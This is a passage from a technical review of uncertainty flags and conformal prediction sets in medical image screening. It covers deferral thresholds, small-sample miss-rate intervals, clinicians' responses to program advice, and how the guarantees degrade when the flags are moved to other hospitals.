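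| Olsson and colleagues | Cancer or benign, 794 biopsies | Conformal set | 22% | Missed cancers fell from 10 to 1 |
| Tchokponhoue and colleagues | Six prostate categories, public slides | Entropy | Varied | Reported as overall error |
| Li and Zhou | Five knee grades, unnamed dataset | Epistemic variance | Varied | Reported as accuracy |
| Verboom and colleagues | Cancer or not, about 20,700 mammography examinations | Entropy | 62% | One cancer found at screening missed |

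All five tests are retrospective. Only Li and Zhou defer by epistemic uncertainty alone, and they report accuracy rather than missed cancers. The two studies that count missed cancers use conformal sets and total entropy. These two studies and the pancreatic cyst study, in which total uncertainty gave the most consistent results, support sending uncertain cases to a human. They provide almost no evidence that disagreement catches dangerous errors that the average prediction would not reveal.

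Retrospective tests also lack biopsy results for women whom the AI would have recalled but the radiologists sent home, so nobody knows what a biopsy at the time would have found. Cancers that appear between screening rounds provide only part of the missing information.

### Ungradable photographs

Retinal screening programs also have reason to call in a human when a photograph is too poor to grade. In *Improving diabetic retinopathy screening using artificial intelligence*, Pinto, Olazarán and colleagues (2025) describe how a check for such photographs works in NaIA-RD, a program that the University Hospital of Navarre in Spain has used routinely since July 2020.

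NaIA-RD contains three networks. The first selects the standard views from a patient's photographs. The second checks whether at least 80% of the retina is visible, and the third estimates the probability of more than mild retinopathy. The program proposes referral if that probability is high enough or if the central photograph is ungradable. None of these outputs measures disagreement between model samples.

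The check for ungradable photographs can catch errors that a disagreement score may miss. Pinto and colleagues note that the third network can give a negative result simply because little of the retina is visible. *Comparison of uncertainty estimation methods for diabetic retinopathy classification using deep learning* (Guillen Fernandez Micheltorena, 2024) found that five-grade models classified low-quality images with confidence, though they flagged artificially noisy ones as uncertain. A separate quality check would send many low-quality photographs to a human regardless of the model's confidence, but Navarre's check recognised only 86% of ungradable images in validation.

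Pinto and colleagues also lowered the threshold for disease from the usual 0.5 to 0.1, which gave the best average of sensitivity and specificity. Under the formula F/(F + M), a threshold of 0.1 treats a miss (M) as nine times as bad as a false alarm (F). The lower threshold moves many doubtful eyes into the referral group without any uncertainty score.

The hospital built its own program after considering six commercial ones with a CE mark, which permits sale in the European Union. None fully suited its patients, cameras and image format. Few could send results directly to the hospital's computer system, and those that could did not provide a detailed image-quality score. In breast screening, Verboom said in August 2025 that she hoped commercial products would add uncertainty estimates, which suggests that such estimates were not yet standard.

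Regulatory authorisation is weak evidence of how a program will perform in a given clinic. Pinto and colleagues note that neither a CE mark nor approval by the US Food and Drug Administration requires a trial of how the product changes care. They cite a comparison in which the sensitivities of seven retinal algorithms in clinical use ranged from 51% to 86%.

### How readers respond to advice from a program

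A flag helps only if the person grading the image acts on it. In Navarre, four general practitioners grade the photographs and refer patients to an ophthalmologist when necessary. Since 2020, they have seen NaIA-RD's proposal before looking at the images. Pinto and colleagues compared 19,828 patients screened before the change with 22,962 screened after it. Theirs is the only study here that measures how a program affects real decisions.

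Three of the four doctors became more sensitive to disease. One doctor accepted 23.4% of the program's proposed referrals, and another accepted 86.6%. An ophthalmologist reviewed a sample of the rejected referrals and judged 93% of them correct. If that figure held for the doctor with the lowest acceptance rate, about 71 of every 100 patients the program proposed to refer would have needed a referral and not received one at this step.

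In Toure and Stephens's test, the best flag sent 265 missed cases to the reader. A reader who overlooked a fifth of them would leave 53 more patients undiagnosed, far more than the difference of 11 between the best per-class score and MI. Training readers to take flags seriously could therefore matter more than improving the score that produces them.

Over-trust in unflagged images is harder to detect. When NaIA-RD proposed no referral, the doctors agreed at least 94.6% of the time. The program may have been right in nearly all these cases, or the doctors may have looked less carefully after seeing a reassuring proposal. The agreement rate can't distinguish these explanations because the doctors saw the proposal first. A blind audit of the images that the doctors and the program agreed didn't need referral could show which is right.

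The same problem affects Pinto and colleagues' most encouraging estimate, which is that NaIA-RD could do the first reading alone and cut the number of cases doctors view by a factor of 4.27, without missing any sight-threatening disease that a doctor had referred. A case that both NaIA-RD and the doctor overlooked would not count as a miss.

Flagging uncertain cases can also leave radiologists with the harder ones. In the Dutch study, the AI's AUROC was 0.96 when its predictions were confident and 0.87 when they were uncertain, and younger women with dense breasts were more likely to be in the uncertain group. If radiologists find the same examinations difficult, a 38% cut in the number they read will save less than 38% of their time. Verboom calls for further research, ideally a prospective trial, to measure the actual saving.

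How a program presents its uncertainty may also influence the reader. Civit-Masot and colleagues show ophthalmologists the two most probable retinal grades and a "quality factor", the ratio between their probabilities. The ratio is 1 for both image A and image B, so the reader needs the names of the grades to distinguish the harmless doubt in A ("healthy or mild") from the dangerous doubt in B ("healthy or severe"). For image C, where the models all agree on the wrong grade, the ratio is 97, which would falsely reassure the reader.

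NaIA-RD makes recommendations, and doctors may respond differently to a message that the program is unsure. *The Screening Tomosynthesis Trial with Advanced Reader Methods (STREAM)* describes the design of a large breast screening trial, which includes a test of reading times. In that test, ten radiologists will read 200 examinations with commercial AI software that gives probabilities of cancer. A similar test could compare readers with and without an uncertainty flag, but 200 examinations would contain too few confident misses to show whether readers had become less careful with unflagged images.

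## Does a flag tuned at one hospital hold at another?

Developers turn an uncertainty score into a flag by setting a threshold, using images they already have. Another hospital may have different cameras, patients and rates of advanced disease.

### Choosing the threshold

A clinic can set the threshold from its workload or from a safety target, as Band and colleagues describe. If its readers can handle 20% of the images, it sets the threshold to flag the most uncertain 20% of a validation set. If it has a safety target, it lowers the threshold until the results on the unflagged images meet the target, and its readers review however many images are flagged.

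Setting a workload threshold requires no labels and only a modest sample. A threshold set to defer 20% of 400 validation images will usually defer within four percentage points of that share of similar new images. With 4,000 validation images, the difference will usually be within about one point. A threshold set to meet a safety target is much less stable because it depends on a few dangerous errors.

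The thyroid ultrasound policy of Sadib and colleagues uses both kinds: an MI threshold for sending images to a radiologist, and a probability cutoff for clearing an image without a biopsy. They set both on 400 images and repeated this on five splits of the data. The MI threshold, which only had to let 80% of images through, ranged from 0.0065 to 0.0111. The probability cutoff, which had to keep at least 98% of the cleared images benign, ranged from 0.010 to 0.378.

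The policy cleared about 9% of images, or roughly 35 in 400. A single cancer among 35 cleared images is enough to miss a 98% target, so one or two images could determine the cutoff. On the test images, the radiologists' share varied from 22.9% to 39.3% across splits.

### How precisely can a small sample measure a miss rate?

Mardhani (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Last-Layer Adaptation of RETFound for Referable Diabetic Retinopathy Screening*, trained small classifiers on features from RETFound to recognise moderate or worse retinopathy. One missed 3 of 154 such eyes (1.9%) in the Indian APTOS collection.

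The usual margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.019 × 0.981 / 154), or 2.2 percentage points. That gives a range from −0.2% to 4.1%, and a miss rate cannot be negative. An exact interval instead asks which true miss rates are compatible with three misses:

- If the true rate were 5.6%, a sample of 154 would contain three or fewer misses only 2.5% of the time.
- If the true rate were 0.4%, it would contain three or more misses only 2.5% of the time.

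The 95% interval therefore runs from 0.4% to 5.6%. The upper end is 14 times the lower, although the test set had 366 photographs.

When Mardhani deferred the 20% of photographs with the highest entropy, the model missed none of the roughly 129 referable eyes that remained. With 95% confidence, this rules out only miss rates above 2.3%. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 such eyes without a miss. In the Finnish screening data, where 1.8% of images showed severe or proliferative disease, a clinic would need about 17,000 photographs to find 300 eyes with disease that severe.

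### What changes at a new hospital

A different mix of patients can change the results even if the network performs the same on each kind of eye. In the retinal deferral experiment, the entropy flag deferred 42% of critical images and 14% of safe ones. If 5% of a clinic's images were critical, the same threshold would defer 15% of all images and leave 12 missed cases per 1,000 images. If half were critical, it would defer 28% and leave 116 missed cases per 1,000. The miss rate also depends on the mix of critical grades, since the Bayesian network missed 41% of moderate cases and 24% of severe ones before deferral.

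Sadib and colleagues did a similar calculation for their thyroid policy. If 5% of nodules were malignant, 99.95% of the images cleared by the program would be benign, but only 29% of its biopsy recommendations would be for cancers. If 70% were malignant, those figures would be 97.9% and 95%.

New equipment and new patients can also change how the network responds to each kind of case. Sadib and colleagues applied their policy, unchanged, to 614 images from another collection. The AUROC for recognising cancer fell from 0.94 to 0.79, and the share of images sent to radiologists rose from 31% to 63%. A stricter version was designed to let half the images through the MI check, but it let through only 21% and sent 84% to radiologists.

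The program cleared only six images, all of them benign. But the share of its biopsy recommendations that were for cancers fell from 95% to 62%. The new collection had fewer malignant images (38% instead of 71%), which alone would have lowered the share to about 83%, and worse predictions caused the rest of the drop.

The flag at least reacted to the new images, but it created a workload that few services could manage. Mardhani's results show a more dangerous failure. The classifier missed three of 154 referable eyes on APTOS but 616 of 844 on DDR, a Chinese collection. Deferring the 20% of DDR photographs with the highest entropy caught 97 of those misses and left 519. Deferring 20% at random would be expected to catch 123.

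Mardhani chose the 20% from the DDR photographs themselves, so the ranking was wrong and a new threshold would not have helped. A classifier trained on DDR, using the same RETFound features, missed 129 eyes. Deferring 20% by entropy reduced this to 72, and deferring by MI reduced it to 83.

Good overall performance at the new hospital does not guarantee that the flag works well there either. Band and colleagues trained networks on American photographs and tested them on APTOS, a set of Indian photographs. With dropout, the AUROC for referable disease was higher on the Indian images (94.0%) than on the American ones (91.4%). Yet when the most uncertain half of the images was referred, accuracy on the rest rose only from 86.8% to 88.1% for the Indian images, compared with 90.9% to 97.4% for the American ones. The AUROC on the remaining Indian images fell to 87.4%.

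Guillen Fernandez Micheltorena also found that five-grade models confidently classified photographs of a different ethnic group and of other eye diseases.

### Do per-class shares recognise unfamiliar inputs?

Toure and Stephens tested whether their scores rise on inputs unlike the training data. They gave handwritten Japanese characters to a network trained on small pictures of clothing, and newborns' records to a network that predicted deaths among adults in intensive care. The table gives the AUROC for telling unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones, averaged over five training runs.

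| Score | Clothing and Japanese characters | Adults and newborns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 − maximum probability | 0.665 | 0.688 |
| Variance, summed over all classes | 0.710 | 0.778 |
| MI | 0.724 | 0.802 |
| Sum of all per-class shares | 0.735 | 0.815 |
| Share of the critical class (death) only | Not applicable | 0.740 |

The sum of the shares did best in both tests, but its lead over MI was about as large as the variation between training runs. With an ensemble on the intensive-care records, the sum scored 0.753 and MI scored 0.752.

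Neither test uses medical images. The intensive-care records are medical data, but they are tables of 44 measurements. The shifts are also far larger than the change from one camera to another. Even so, a randomly chosen image of a Japanese character would get a lower score than a randomly chosen image of clothing about one time in four.

Restricting the score to the critical class made detection worse here, although it had helped with deferral on the Bayesian retinal network. The average share for death rose by 30% on newborns, while the share for survival more than doubled. The network must have rated death as more likely than survival for some newborns, because the less likely of two outcomes always has the larger share, and the average share for survival (0.030) was slightly above that for death (0.029). Toure and Stephens say that the network predicted almost no risk of death for newborns,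 which therefore cannot be true of all of them.

A service could defer images by a critical-grade score and separately monitor the sum over all grades for signs of unfamiliar input.

### Prediction sets with a guarantee

Conformal prediction, which Olsson and colleagues used on prostate biopsies, comes with a guarantee about how often its set of plausible grades contains the true one. The common "split" version has three steps:

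1. The developer takes n labelled images that played no part in training and scores how badly the network's output fits each true grade. A simple score is 1 minus the probability of that grade.
2. The developer sorts these scores and takes the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the tolerated error rate. With 366 images and α = 0.05, this is the 349th smallest.
3. For a new image, the set contains every grade whose score is no higher than that value. If the value is 0.93, the set contains every grade with a probability of at least 0.07.

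If the new image comes from the same population as the 366, the score of its true grade is equally likely to take any of 367 ranks, so it falls within the first 349 about 95% of the time. This is true even for a poor network, although its sets will be large. Statisticians call the fraction of sets that contain the true grade *coverage*. This report uses *set coverage* to avoid confusion with the fraction of images a model keeps.

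The coverage guarantee is an average over all patients. If 5% of eyes have severe disease, a method could reach 95% coverage while omitting the true grade from the set for every severe case. Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025), in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, found a milder version of this problem in skin images. The sets met the overall target but contained the true label too rarely for melanoma and more often than necessary for ordinary moles.

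Mehrtens and colleagues also warn against keeping an image just because its set contains a single label. In a two-category task, a method could reach 90% set coverage by giving both labels for 90% of images and only the wrong label for the other 10%, so every single-label answer would be wrong. Single-label answers are usually more accurate than the rest, but that comes from the network's confidence, and the coverage guarantee does not ensure it.

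Large sets can also be hard to use. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* compared prediction sets with the labels several experts gave the same images. The sets reliably contained the true class but often included unlikely classes.

### Retinal prediction sets on outside data

In *Uncertainty-Aware AI-Assisted Diabetic Retinopathy Grading from Fundus Images with Ordinal Conformal Prediction*, Hasan, Nayeem and Alghamdi (2026) tested whether the guarantee holds on other image collections. They trained three types of network on 2,930 APTOS photographs and calibrated the prediction sets on another 366. They then tested on 455 photographs from IDRiD, another Indian collection, and 1,744 from Messidor-2. Severe disease (grade 3 on a scale of 0 to 4) made up about 5% of the training images and 18% of IDRiD.

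They compared a standard method, adaptive prediction sets, with one that respects the order of the grades. The standard method adds grades from most to least probable until their total probability reaches a threshold, so a set can contain grades 1 and 3 without 2. The ordinal method starts at the most probable grade and adds only a neighbouring grade at each step. It uses the order to build the set, whereas the ordinal uncertainty measures of Haas and Hüllermeier use it to score disagreement. The results below are for a 95% target, averaged over five training runs.

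| Network and method | Set coverage, APTOS | Set coverage, IDRiD | Set coverage, severe eyes in IDRiD | Average set size, IDRiD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard | 0.978 | 0.907 | 0.750 | 2.89 |
| ResNet-50, ordinal | 0.974 | 0.939 | 0.945 | 3.03 |
| EfficientNet-B0, standard | 0.962 | 0.827 | 0.636 | 2.17 |
| EfficientNet-B0, ordinal | 0.965 | 0.855 | 0.860 | 2.32 |

All four met the target on APTOS and missed it on IDRiD. With ResNet-50, the standard method's figure was 0.907 overall but 0.750 for severe eyes. The ordinal method raised the severe-eye figure to 0.945. Based on 84 severe eyes, the 95% intervals are 0.643 to 0.843 for the standard method and 0.883 to 0.990 for the ordinal method, so the improvement is too large to be a sampling accident.

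The gain comes largely from the severe grade's position on the scale. An unbroken set that contains grades 2 and 4 must also contain grade 3, whether or not the network detected severe disease. Proliferative disease, at the end of the scale, does not benefit in this way. With EfficientNet-B0 and a 90% target, set coverage for that grade was 0.688 with the ordinal method and 0.706 with the standard one. The ResNet-50 rates correspond to about 16 more severe eyes with the true grade in the set, but only 15 more eyes overall, so coverage of the other grades combined fell slightly.

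These figures also do not measure critical misses. If an eye with severe disease gets a set containing only "moderate", that counts as a failure, even though the patient would still be referred. The dangerous failure is a set containing only grades too mild for referral. Hasan and colleagues suggest referring patients when the highest grade in the set reaches a chosen level, but they did not test this rule. Because the sets contain three of the five grades on average, the rule could refer many healthy people.

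On Messidor-2, Hasan and colleagues used a third network, a vision transformer. At the 95% target, set coverage was only 0.741 with the ordinal method and 0.714 with the standard one. More severe disease cannot explain the shortfall, because only 4% of the Messidor-2 eyes were severe and 58% were healthy. The ordinal method's coverage had a standard deviation of 0.159 across the five training runs, so retraining the same design could change the result considerably.

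### Which guarantees can a hospital restore, and with what labels?

Several methods can adapt a threshold or prediction set to a new hospital. They differ in what they control and in the data they need.

| Method | What it controls | Local data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighting for a new mix of grades | Average set coverage | The proportion of patients with each grade |
| Reweighting for new types of image | Average set coverage | Unlabelled images |
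| Recalibration | Average set coverage | A random sample of graded images |
| A separate threshold for each grade | Set coverage within each grade | At least 19 images of each grade for a 95% target |
| Risk control | Average miss rate | Critical images, at least 99 for a 1% target |

**Reweighting** needs the fewest labels but makes the strongest assumptions. Mehrtens and colleagues suggest using past patient records to estimate how common each diagnosis is. This works only if eyes of the same grade look alike at both hospitals, which a new camera could prevent. Weighting by image type assumes that the same image would get the same grade at both hospitals, and that the original data include images like those at the new hospital. In *A Generalizable and Interpretable Framework for Molecular Subtype Classification*, a study of pancreatic cancer that did not use images, a weighted method had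 set coverage of 0.847, the same as without weights and below the target of 0.95.

**Recalibration** repeats the three conformal steps on local images without retraining the network. Mehrtens and colleagues used 1,000 graded examples to restore the guarantee for tissue images from new hospitals. *High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs* also used 1,000 and reached 94.6% against a 95% target. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Jebeli, Eslami and colleagues (2026) tested binary classifiers for three eye diseases on a pool of over 242,000 photographs. Calibrating on a fifth of the test images brought average set coverage close to the target across varied settings.

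Recalibration does not make the network better at classifying the new images, so the prediction sets may have to grow. In the pancreatic cancer study, recalibrating on 37 local cases raised set coverage to 0.984, but the program then gave no answer for 61% of patients.

**Separate thresholds** for each grade address the failure on severe eyes. The developer runs the conformal steps once per grade, using only images of that grade. With a 95% target and fewer than 19 images, the position in the second step lies beyond the end of the list, so every set must include that grade. With exactly 19, the worst-fitting image alone determines the threshold. A random sample of 1,000 photographs with the Finnish share of severe and proliferative disease would contain about 18 such eyes in total, too few even if the two grades were merged.

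**Risk control** sets a limit on an error rate instead of on set coverage. *Conformal Risk Control for Pulmonary Nodule Detection* (2024) gives the rule for missed lung nodules. Applied to deferral, it chooses the highest uncertainty threshold at which

(n / (n + 1)) × R + 1 / (n + 1) ≤ α

Here n is the number of critical calibration images, R is the fraction of them that the model keeps and labels safe, and α is the permitted miss rate. With 154 critical images, the rule permits six misses when α is 5% and none when α is 1%.

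The rule requires an error rate that never rises as the model defers more images. R meets this condition, but the critical miss rate that Toure and Stephens use does not, because it leaves out deferred images. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) extends the method to rates that can rise, adding a correction for how much the chosen threshold depends on individual calibration images.

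Both versions control the average over many possible calibration samples, but a hospital has only one. An alternative called Learn-then-Test limits the chance that the chosen threshold breaks the target. With that chance set at 10%, a simple version would permit only three misses in 154 for the same 5% limit. If the ranking is poor, no method can meet the target without deferring many images. When most misses are unanimous errors, the only threshold that meets the target may defer nearly every image.

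A hospital also has to notice when its data have changed, because a method that does well on the original data can still fail on the new data. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026), which used tabular data instead of images, found set coverage of 84% to 100% on validation data but 12% to 100% on later test data. In *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026), set coverage for kidney disease models fell to between 22% and 25% on another hospital's records, against a target of 90%. Two of the models gave a single answer for at least 99% of these patients, and about three quarters of those answers were wrong.

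A small local sample can reveal a change of that size. Olsson and colleagues needed 49 biopsies to detect a new scanner, and 10 to 12 when the laboratory was new as well. An average may not reveal smaller changes. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) used a mix in which 90% of the images came from a familiar hospital and 10% from a new one. Standard conformal sets met their 90% target overall but missed it on the images for which the network was least reliable.
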